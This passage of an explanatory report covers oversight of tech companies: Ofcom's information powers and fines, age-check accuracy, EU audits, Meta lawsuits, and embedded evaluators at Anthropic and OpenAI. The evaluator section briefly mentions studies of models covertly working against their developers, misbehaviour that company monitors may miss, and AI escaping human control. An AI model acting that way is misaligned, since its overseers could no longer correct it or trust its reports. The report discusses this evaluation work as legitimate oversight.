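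Default settings for teenagers still depend on age checks, but a law can reduce that dependence by requiring the safer settings for everyone until they prove they are adults. Age-checking software will still make mistakes, but more of them will affect adults, who will be wrongly blocked from sending a message or seeing a video. Those adults will complain, unlike an 11-year-old who gets past the check, so the regulator will learn about the mistakes.

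## Regulators and legislators: interviews, staffing and powers to demand information

Britain chose broad duties for its Online Safety Act and took six years to turn its first proposals into law. *Regulatory capacity capture* (Neudert, 2023) attributes part of the difficulty to how little the government knew about the companies it wanted to regulate.

Lisa-Maria Neudert, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, held 33 interviews between March and December 2021, while the bill was still in draft. Of her 34 interviewees, 19 worked for regulators or elsewhere in government, and ten for civil society groups, universities or legal consultancies. Only five worked for platforms, as lobbyists or public affairs staff, so most of what she heard about the companies' motives came from outsiders. Because the interviews took place more than three years before Ofcom could enforce the law, they show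 what officials lacked without legal powers, but not how officials have used those powers since.

### What officials could see in 2021

Neudert describes a regulator's capacity in terms of four resources:

- **Information:** facts about what companies do, and the technical knowledge that policy decisions depend on.
- **Authority:** the power, in law or in practice, to make others act.
- **Treasure:** money, which can buy some of the other resources.
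- **Organised expertise:** professional staff who know how to use what the regulator has.

Money was the government's smallest problem. It had set aside more than £110 million for the bill, and many civil servants thought this was enough. Meta reportedly spent $13 billion on safety between 2016 and 2021, but Neudert warns against comparing the two figures, because platforms have to pay for moderating content, while regulators pay only for overseeing that moderation.

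The government could not order platforms to remove harmful but lawful content, so it asked them to apply their own rules. In 2020, after people who blamed 5G for the coronavirus set fire to phone masts, the minister responsible demanded that platforms adopt stricter policies. They reportedly complied, though they could have refused.

Information was scarcest where it mattered most, as Neudert's analysis of officials' access shows.

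| What the platforms held | What officials could see |
|---|---|
| Algorithm designs, code and product experiments | Nothing |
| Records of how users behaved | Little, mostly totals and outside researchers' analyses |
| Individual cases and moderation decisions | Little, and only what a company chose to share |
| Terms of service, content rules and transparency reports | The published versions, which were often unclear or incomplete |

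One interviewee said that officials know what is in a packet of cigarettes and every buyer gets the same thing, whereas every user of social media sees something different and officials didn't know why. Civil servants struggled to find evidence for their policy briefings, which their superiors then sent back for revision. Several said platforms had refused specific requests, including requests for data on the effects of their policies on anti-vaccine content.

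### Captured by the facts

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates, or of some other party, instead of the public's. People usually associate it with lobbying and job offers, and Neudert found signs of both. Four of her five industry interviewees had worked in British government departments. But a regulator can also become captured without any corruption, because it depends on companies for facts.

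Suppose an official has to brief a minister on how strangers contact children. She has no data of her own, so she asks a platform. Its staff accurately tell her how many abusive messages they removed last year, and discuss at length which messages should count as abusive. They don't mention the feature that recommends children's accounts to adults. Her briefing is accurate, but the company has in effect chosen its subject, which is removing messages. The resulting law may be about removing messages too.

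Several of Neudert's interviewees said platforms volunteered a great deal about content that was harmful but lawful, and much less about risks. Lorna Woods, a law professor who had advised on the bill, called this emphasis on types of content "a muddying of the waters". Two interviewees said platform staff, whom one compared to "a naughty child between parents", had told different policymakers conflicting things, depending on what each wanted to hear.

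These accounts are good evidence that officials depended on the platforms and worried about it, but weaker evidence that the platforms withheld information to shape the law. A company might also refuse a request because of privacy law, trade secrets or a badly worded question. Parliament dropped the bill's duties on harmful but lawful content for adults, though both free-speech groups and technology companies had opposed them. The finished Act also gave Ofcom powers that a fully captured government would have been unlikely to grant.

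For a later thesis, Neudert extended the work to 93 interviews in Britain, Germany and the United States. In *A Decade of Regulating Tech Giants*, Neudert (2025) concludes that a state that depends on platforms' resources keeps its regulatory power only where the rules are clear and it can enforce them.

### How a power to demand information works

The biggest change since 2021 is that companies can no longer simply decline to answer. Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work, provided that the demand is proportionate. The process usually goes like this:

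1. Ofcom decides what it needs to know and normally sends the company a draft notice, so that the company can point out questions it cannot answer or would misunderstand.
2. Ofcom issues the final notice, with a deadline. The company now has a legal duty to reply.
3. If the company doesn't reply, or replies incompletely, Ofcom can investigate and fine it. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime.
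4. Ofcom can check the answers by appointing an outside expert or by watching the company's systems operate in real time.

By 18 November 2025, Ofcom had issued 232 final notices and found three services in breach of their duty to answer, with several more cases open, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025). The other answers may not have been complete, but this is a far better response than Steve Wood got when he wrote to companies with no legal power to make them answer. Ofcom also orders services to preserve a child's data after the child dies. It sent 119 of these orders between September 2025 and May 2026, and services responded to every one, though preserving data is easier than explaining it.

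Fines for ignoring information requests have been small. In the year to March 2026, Ofcom fined Kick Online Entertainment, which runs a pornography site, £800,000 for failing to check ages and £30,000 for not answering information requests, as Ofcom's *Annual Report and Accounts* (2026) records. It added £200 a day for up to 60 days, making the maximum fine for not answering £42,000. In September, Ofcom fined another pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering (Ofcom, 2026).

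Ofcom didn't need these companies' answers to prove the larger violation, because anybody can visit a pornography site and see whether it asks for proof of age. If it had needed them, the companies would have saved money by not answering. Since nobody can inspect a recommendation algorithm that way, a platform with damaging internal research would have good reason to withhold it and risk a £42,000 penalty. Ofcom would need to fine it far more than that. The law allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

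Information powers can also take a long time to work when a company resists. In February 2023 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent Twitter a legal notice asking how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. The company, by then called X, left some questions unanswered and was fined A$610,500. It argued in court that the notice had lapsed because Twitter Inc. had merged into X Corp. and no longer existed. A judge rejected the argument in October 2024, 20 months after the notice was sent.

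### Getting an answer and understanding it

A regulator can obtain a document much faster than it can learn to interpret one. Suppose users upload 10,000 harmful videos to a platform in a month. The platform's software detects 4,000 of them, and the platform removes 3,800. The company can truthfully tell the regulator that it removes 95% of the harmful videos it detects, though it has removed only 38% of those uploaded. An official who doesn't think to ask how many the software missed will wrongly conclude that the platform removes most harmful videos.

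An official needs expertise to write an information notice as well as to understand the answer, because a company only has to answer the question in the notice. If she asks for "all research on teenagers' wellbeing", she may miss a study that the company filed under user retention. Someone who has worked on a recommendation system would know what such studies are called and which team runs them.

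By May 2026, Ofcom had sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube detailed, binding requests for information about how they keep harmful content away from children. TikTok and YouTube maintained that their feeds were already safe for children, but Ofcom's survey of children gave it reason to doubt this. Ofcom (2026) said it was "interrogating their responses" and considering expert audits and remote inspection to verify them.

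Ofcom was more confident about age checks. In July it said it seriously doubted that age inference, which estimates users' ages from their behaviour, was fit for purpose as some popular platforms used it (Ofcom, 2026). It opened a case against TikTok the next day (Ofcom, *Investigation into TikTok Information Technologies UK Limited*, 2026). Criticising a specific method takes technical judgement, which suggests that Ofcom had acquired some of the expertise that Neudert's interviewees found lacking. The investigation should test that judgement, since TikTok's engineers will presumably dispute it.

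### Staff, cases and unpaid fines

Ofcom's Online Safety Group had 283 people at the end of November 2025, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2025). Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, gave a figure of 450 in October 2026, in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He was probably also counting people who work on online safety in other parts of Ofcom, so the difference may not reflect new hiring. The staff include technologists, lawyers, researchers and analysts, but the totals don't show how many could follow an argument about a ranking algorithm.

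More than 100,000 services fall under the Act, or over 200 for each of Cheshire's 450 people. Ofcom directly supervises only 40 of the most prominent, its head of online safety explains (Griffiths, *Making life safer online*, 2026). Supervision means learning how a company's business and systems work, then telling it what to change. In April 2026 Ofcom demanded more than 70 risk assessments from over 30 providers (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications issued formal information requests to more than 30 providers*, 2026). The assessments let its staff compare what similar companies say about similar risks.

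For the other services, Ofcom has to rely largely on the companies' own assessments and on what other people notice. Since January it has also accepted "super-complaints", in which approved organisations present evidence of a serious risk. This is fire-alarm oversight, with better-informed people raising the alarm. A children's charity can report a pattern that no single 11-year-old would recognise, though it still has no access to the company's internal information.

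Ofcom investigated nearly 100 services in its first year of enforcement, and more than 80 of them were pornography sites. Starting there was sensible because the harm was serious and the violation easy to see. But a missing age check is about the simplest thing for a regulator to judge, so these cases are little evidence of whether Ofcom can evaluate a recommendation algorithm or a company's account of its own risks. It will have to do so in the TikTok case and in its investigation of Meta's risk assessments, which it opened on 6 October (Ofcom, *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties*, 2026).

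Ofcom has also collected little of the money it is owed in fines. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, or less than 2% of the total, according to a letter to Parliament, Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*. Most of the services Ofcom had pursued were small and based overseas, and some had set up their companies in places that make owners hard to trace. Ofcom can't ask a court to block a site merely because its owner hasn't paid.

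More technical expertise would not solve this problem of reach. An unpaid fine can still have an effect if the company changes its behaviour to avoid harsher penalties, and AVS Group, which runs 18 pornography sites, introduced new age checks after a £1 million fine. Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more readily, partly because they usually have British assets that Ofcom could seize.

Other regulators have similar constraints. The European Commission had well over 100 people working on the Digital Services Act in early 2025, plus a research centre in Seville with its own data scientists, but it did not impose its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, until December 2025, two years after opening the case. If legislators pass an ambitious law without funding expert staff to enforce it, the main result is that companies write more reports. *Online Safety Regulations Around The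 World* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Agrawal and Yap, 2025) compares 26 laws in 19 jurisdictions and recommends that governments give enforcement to independent agencies with adequate funding and expert staff.

### Do legislators need to understand the technology?

Neudert's interviewees thought politicians had the worst gaps in expertise. Some believed that senior politicians relied on their own experience as users, and so oversimplified the problems. Relying on that experience confuses fluency in using a technology with technical expertise.

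In the best-known example, 44 US senators questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for about five hours in April 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. Orrin Hatch, then 84, asked how Facebook could sustain a business in which users don't pay. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." The exchange became a standard joke about legislators who don't understand technology.

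The joke was a little unfair to Hatch. In the same few minutes he had made fun of people who were shocked that free services share data with advertisers, so he evidently knew how Facebook made money. Some of the best questions that day needed no technical skill. Senator Dick Durbin asked Zuckerberg whether he would share the name of the hotel where he had stayed the night before. Zuckerberg said no, which made Durbin's point about privacy. Senator Roger Wicker asked whether Facebook could track people's browsing after they logged off, and Zuckerberg said his staff would have to get back to him.

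Wicker's question was clear and important, and a senator who knew more about the technology could hardly have improved it. But he had nobody who had already found out the answer, or who could tell him whether the eventual reply was complete. Each senator had five minutes. Facebook sent several hundred pages of written answers two months later, when far fewer people were paying attention.

Congress used to employ people for this kind of work at its Office of Technology Assessment. The office, founded in 1972, had about 140 permanent staff and produced some 750 reports on subjects from nuclear war to computerised records. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save about $22 million a year. Critics also complained that its reports duplicated other agencies' work and often arrived too late to affect a vote. Since 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending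 for Congress, has rebuilt some of this capacity with a science and technology team.

It is hard to show that such advice changes laws. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress barred most private employers from doing so. The report probably helped, but trade unions and civil liberties groups had campaigned for the ban.

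Experiments offer firmer evidence, though on simpler questions. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. These mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. In an American state legislature, Adam Zelizer (2018) found that legislators who received staff briefings on a bill were more likely to co-sponsor it. Politicians seem to use good information when they get it. But tax reminders are cheap and have no powerful opponents, and advice about recommendation algorithms would meet much more resistance.

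A public affairs employee at one platform told Neudert that legislators' ignorance mattered less than their overconfidence, and asked whether people who regulate aerospace "know how planes fly". This is a reasonable argument about legislators, because a senator can vote sensibly on aviation safety without understanding lift if she has staff who do and knows what to ask them. She might ask what would show that the company is wrong, who has checked its figures, and what it has chosen not to measure.

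Even if legislators don't know how planes fly, someone working for the public must. Aviation authorities employ engineers and test pilots, and people can die when these authorities rely too heavily on manufacturers. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the safety approval of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

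### Could a regulator certify a platform as safe?

A "presumptive ban", a proposal that gained support in 2026, would make regulators' expertise much more important, because platforms would stay closed to teenagers until they showed a regulator that they were safe. Supporters hope that companies would redesign their products to win back teenage users, whereas an Australian-style ban gives them no such incentive. More than 140 civil society groups have asked the European Commission to require safety certification before services open to children, and a Canadian bill would let platforms avoid a ban for teenagers by showing that they are safe.

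Owen Bennett, who used to run Ofcom's international online safety work, doubts that today's regulators could deliver a presumptive teen social media ban, under which platforms would have to be certified as safe before teenagers could use them (*Can Regulators Actually Deliver a Presumptive Teen Social Media Ban?*, 2026). He argues that regulators now look for evidence that a company has broken a rule, which may be as simple as a missing risk assessment. A certifier would have to ask "are we sure this platform is a safe environment for teenagers?", and would need far more data and better tests to answer. Bennett also argues that nobody praises officials for approving a safe service, while approving one that later harms children could ruin them.

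These two problems make each other worse. Suppose an official would suffer 20 times as much from approving a harmful service as from refusing a safe one. She will approve only if she is more than about 95% sure that the service is safe (20 chances in 21). She starts out 80% sure and has a weak test, which safe services pass 80% of the time and harmful ones 50% of the time. A pass raises her confidence only to about 86%, so she refuses. With a better test, which safe services pass 95% of the time and harmful ones 10% of the time, a pass raises it to about 97%, so she approves.

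An official with only weak tests will therefore refuse everybody, which turns the presumptive ban into an ordinary one. Companies would have no reason to spend money on safer designs if she could not recognise them as safer. Some supporters of bans might be content with that result, but it would defeat the purpose of letting platforms prove their case.

Bennett thinks the proposal could still work if governments defined "safe" precisely, let independent assessors share the work, and made regulators publish the companies' evidence and the reasons for each decision. Governments would also have to consider the wider effects, including whether unelected officials should decide which platforms teenagers may use and whether certification would shut out small companies that can't afford it.

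He may underrate how the proposal would encourage platforms to share their internal research. Under present rules they have little reason to volunteer it, but a platform that stood to gain millions of teenage users would want to show whatever research supported its case. Moving the burden of proof could narrow the information gap, although the company would still choose its most flattering studies, and the regulator would need enough expertise to ask for the rest.

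Defining "safe" precisely is the hardest of Bennett's conditions to meet. A list of features, such as no messages from strangers and no autoplay, would be easy to check, but Parliament could have required those features by law. A limit on harm, such as a cap on the share of teenagers who see self-harm videos in a month, would be harder to check because the company holds most of the data. Platforms also change constantly, unlike an approved medicine, whose formula stays the same. If a platform adjusted its ranking algorithm a week after approval, the regulator would have to decide whether it was still the product that had passed.

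## Independent tests and audits of what companies say

A regulator who had to certify a platform as safe would probably need borrowed expertise, which is technical judgement that an overseer gets from auditors, researchers, rival parties or insiders. She would not have to test the product herself, but she would still have to choose whom to trust and interpret their findings. The company may also control what the expert sees.

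### Trying Instagram's safety tools

Outsiders can test some claims without the company's help. Meta promised parents "peace of mind" when it launched Instagram's Teen Accounts in September 2024. A year later, Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) described tests of the safety features Meta had announced. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, ran the first tests in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him on a second round in June and July. The campaigning organisations Fairplay, ParentsSOS and the Molly Rose Foundation also backed the report.

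The testers opened Instagram accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and ill-intentioned strangers. They left the teenagers' settings at their defaults, then tried 47 of the 53 features listed on Meta's website, each in a realistic situation, and recorded the screen. To test the limits on messages, for instance, they wrote to a teenager from the account of an adult she didn't follow.

| Rating | What it meant | Features |
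|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get around in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Worked, but only reduced the harm or left the user to find and switch it on | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Worked as Meta described, without the user having to look for it | 8 (17%) |

In March, the adult's message arrived, although Meta had said this was impossible. Meta seems to have fixed the fault before the second round of tests. The testers also sent a bullying message from one teenager's account to another, and Instagram delivered it without a warning.

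Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to TribLive. It also said that teenagers in the new accounts had seen less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact. Both sides could be right, since a filter that is easy to get around may still stop people who don't try. But Meta's claim depends on its own records, which outsiders cannot check.

The 64% figure overstates how many of Instagram's current tools were broken, because nine of the red features appeared to be discontinued. Without them, 21 of 38 features were red (55%) and 8 were green (21%). The count also gives a minor feature the same weight as a limit on messages from strangers. Fairplay acknowledges that the tests cannot measure how often teenagers come to harm.

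Some of the people behind the report were campaigning for a law that Meta opposed, so a regulator might reasonably doubt their neutrality. But she can repeat the message test herself rather than trust them. The tests also found faults that complaints might never have revealed, since Fairplay cites a Meta estimate that fewer than 1% of users report their harmful experiences.

A later study of four platforms, including Snapchat and TikTok, found that 51 of 86 advertised child-safety features were broken, missing or hard to find in the settings, according to the Social Science Research Council. New Mexico's investigators similarly used decoy accounts to gather evidence for their case against Meta.

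### How accurate are age checks?

Measuring how well software estimates ages from faces requires many people whose ages the testers already know, so two test accounts are not enough. The Australian government commissioned such a test from the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age-check products. The Age Assurance Technology Trial looked at more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. Some matched users to documents, some estimated age from features such as the face or hand movements, and others inferred it from information that a service already held.

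The trial concluded in 2025 that age checks could work privately, efficiently and effectively. But the software wrongly rejected about 8.5% of 16-year-olds, according to Particle.news' *Australia's Age-Check Report Backs Under-16 Social Media Ban*, and was unreliable in a "grey zone" of two to three years around the cutoff. Near the cutoff, it was also less accurate for female-presenting users and for people who were not white. In preliminary results, face-scanning tools had estimated users' ages to within 18 months 85% of the time, as Particle.news' *Australia’s Age Assurance Trial Finds Tech Viable* reports.

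An average error of a year or two matters because many of the users a platform has to classify are within a year of the age limit. Suppose the software's estimates follow a bell curve centred on a user's true age, and the platform accepts anyone whose estimated age is 16 or over.

| User's true age | Mistake | Average error of one year | Average error of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13½ | Accepts the child | 2% | 16% |
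| 15½ | Accepts the child | 34% | 42% |
| 16½ | Rejects the teenager | 34% | 42% |

The software's average error is two years, so it does only slightly better than a coin toss for the two older users. It is much more useful for keeping out a 13-year-old.

The trial's solution was a second check for uncertain cases. A platform might accept users who look 18 or over, reject those who look under 14, and ask everyone in between for other evidence of age. If the software's estimates were off by a year on average, about 86% of users aged 15½ or 16½ would fall in between, so the software would settle very few cases near the age limit. Many teenagers that age don't have a document to show instead.

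The low rejection rate for 16-year-olds may also come with a high acceptance rate for younger users. If a product estimated ages within 18 months 85% of the time but rejected only 8.5% of users aged 16½, it would have to err towards accepting people. Under the same bell-curve assumption, it would accept about two thirds of those aged 15½. The trial's two figures may describe different products, so this is not an estimate of any real product's performance, but it shows why overseers should ask how often a product wrongly accepts users as well as how often it wrongly rejects them.

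The organisers of Australia's age-check trial announced in June 2025 that the checks could work, but Guardian Australia's *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban* noted that their preliminary findings included no data on accuracy. It also reported that the organisers had found "concerning evidence" that some vendors wanted to collect too much personal information. Parliament had already passed the minimum-age law by then, so the trial could not inform that decision.

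The government went further than the trial when it called the technology effective in protecting young Australians from harmful content. The trial tested products, but even a good product can't protect anyone if platforms don't use it, and in the first months of the Australian law they often didn't. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part F* explicitly left policymakers to decide whether and how to restrict access by age.

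The published findings also include promotional language. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's page for its main report, *Part A*, praises one vendor for "low-friction, high-trust verification". The same page corrects the report's statement that Snap's system uses biometric information, when it uses information about behaviour. The testing company's usual customers are the vendors whose products it was assessing. That doesn't prove bias, but a minister who cannot judge the statistics has to consider that a bad result might disappoint those customers.

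### Europe's audits and data requests

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders two ways to examine a company that runs a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under Article 37, each of these companies must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce risks to children. The auditor has a right to see the relevant data and premises, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to say what it will change or why it won't. It must then publish the audit, but may remove confidential information.

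The first audits came out in November 2024, and most of the auditors were large accounting or consulting firms. The audits gave the public a detailed list of each company's duties, with opinions on most of them, some negative. But an accountant can't tell what to measure from a phrase like "reasonable and proportionate". Under the Commission's detailed rules, a company gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor with no better benchmark may just check whether the company did what it had planned. The Commission opened the case that led to its first fine, against X, almost a year before any audit appeared.

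Article 40 lets researchers study a platform's internal data. They apply to a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will study a risk the Act covers. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to supply the data. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. Steve Wood had no such power behind him when he wrote to companies, and most ignored his letters.

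This route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. By late 2026, researchers had had about a year to apply, negotiate, analyse the data and publish, which is very little time for academic work. A separate right to study public data, such as posts and view counts, has had a more visible effect. The fine on X was partly for obstructing that right, and the Commission has also accused Meta and TikTok of making access too difficult.

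Audits and researchers' access to platform data can make up for each other's weaknesses. Researchers choose their own questions and don't depend on the platform for fees, but each studies only a small part of it. An auditor checks all of the platform's duties but may be lenient to avoid losing it as a client.

### Choosing an expert without being one

The best evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they inspect comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where state rules required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent teams measuring the same plants found that 59% did.

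For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

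The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Measuring smoke is also far simpler than auditing a recommendation algorithm. Still, the same profession produced honest reports when the incentives changed, so the false ones did not come from ignorance. Hiring more qualified auditors may therefore not be enough to improve audits.

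The Digital Services Act provides some protection against this. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, cannot take a fee that depends on the result, and must step down after ten years. But the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat factories did.

A regulator who cannot follow an auditor's reasoning can still measure how often the auditor is right. Suppose the regulator has an engineer put ten faults into a copy of an app and asks two firms to test it. If one finds nine and the other finds three, the regulator learns which is better at finding faults of that kind. This requires an engineer, but only occasionally. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the better firm would probably find fewer than nine in ten real faults.

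She can also ask whether another expert could repeat the test and get the same result. Anyone can repeat Béjar's test, but an audit of confidential records is much harder to repeat because only the company can give a second auditor access to them.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies began to offer outsiders this kind of internal access in 2026. In October Anthropic, the maker of Claude, said it was giving access similar to an employee's to staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and should hold no shares in the company.

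EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

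Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is a little generous, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He points out that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. He thinks METR would fail the independence rules for accountants.

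METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first assessment under these terms, though it used free computing credit, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

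METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic, its host. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence against Gyges's view, although METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question of whether the catastrophic risks were low.

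Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

The right to disclose this matters because Milgrom's argument about silence works only if the overseer can tell that something is missing. METR's readers can tell. But they can't infer that the missing evidence is bad, as they could with a platform that hides its safety score, because a company has a good commercial reason to hide research methods whatever the evidence shows.

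In Britain, a parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but wrote that the company accepted "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a copy by 11 December.

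Byrne has the better argument on this point, since a private copy would help competitors only if it leaked. His committee might still struggle to interpret it, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain what much of the redacted evidence meant. Members of Parliament would probably need another expert to help them understand the first expert's report.

### Who can hold back a finding at OpenAI

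OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements the company made with four outside groups in November 2026. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR is looking for misbehaviour during training that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

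The published terms differ in what each company can keep from the public.

| Evaluator and host | Who sets the access | What the host can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, at a level similar to its own risk staff | Sensitive information in set categories, which Anthropic interprets | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
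| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | How redactions or a refusal to confirm affected its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which decides on each further request | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside the company | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

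Neither company claims a right to suppress a finding because it is unfavourable. But the last restriction on Transluce amounts to a veto over a whole subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one internal model but cannot publish the results. Outsiders know least about internal models, which a company may use for months before releasing anything similar. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so at least one overseer will see them. OpenAI also had to approve Transluce's staff before they started.

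OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly accept a similar rule, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. Such a delay is harder to justify when the finding concerns a company's judgement, because a software update will not fix that.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training".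 OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

Outsiders can't easily settle that dispute, but they know about it only because Apollo had insisted on the right to discuss the limits of its evaluation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right essential. Without it, readers might have mistaken a narrow finding by Apollo for a broad one. If six evaluators see only one stage of one model's training and find nothing wrong, they can draw conclusions only about that stage.

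Even with full access, evaluators would lack agreed standards like those accountants use to check a company's books. Nobody has agreed how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is therefore premature. In her view, companies should publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop. Redactions on the scale of Anthropic's make that difficult.

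Governments could at least change who pays evaluators and who grants them access. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments might support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A central fund that assigned evaluators to companies would resemble the system that worked in Gujarat. This would require a law, because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also decide which ones to admit and when they leave.

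## Court cases and insiders' documents

A company loses much of that choice once somebody sues it. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath before trial, a process called discovery. At trial, each side presents its evidence and challenges its opponent's. The judge or jury doesn't need special knowledge of the technology beforehand, because the parties are supposed to supply it.

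Meta lost two such cases on consecutive days in March 2026, one in New Mexico and the other in Los Angeles.

### New Mexico's decoy accounts

New Mexico's case against Meta began in 2023, when state investigators ran a test that didn't require the company's help. They opened accounts in the names of invented children aged 14 or under, then documented the sexual solicitations the accounts received and how Meta responded, according to CBS News' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law*. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta that December.

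Torrez couldn't simply hold Meta responsible for what predators wrote, because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for their users' posts. According to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a New Mexico Department of Justice briefing for legislators, the complaint deliberately targeted Meta's own conduct instead. It focused on how the company had designed its platforms and what it had told the public about their safety.

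The jury could judge those public statements without understanding any algorithms, because its task was to compare what Meta told the public with what its employees told each other. Jurors considered whether particular remarks by Mark Zuckerberg and two other executives had misled users. They also worked through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, such as its problems enforcing the ban on under-13s.

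Meta's lawyers replied that the company discloses the risks and works hard to remove harmful material, though some gets through. On 24 March the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law.

The law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, so the jurors also had to count violations. The judge told them to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because they did not know the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had known. The jurors settled on 75,000 people and the maximum penalty, for a total of $375 million. Every additional thousand people cost Meta $5 million. About 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 were using Instagram each month in early 2024, but no record could show how many of them would have stayed away after a proper warning.

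### Documents, experts and a former engineer

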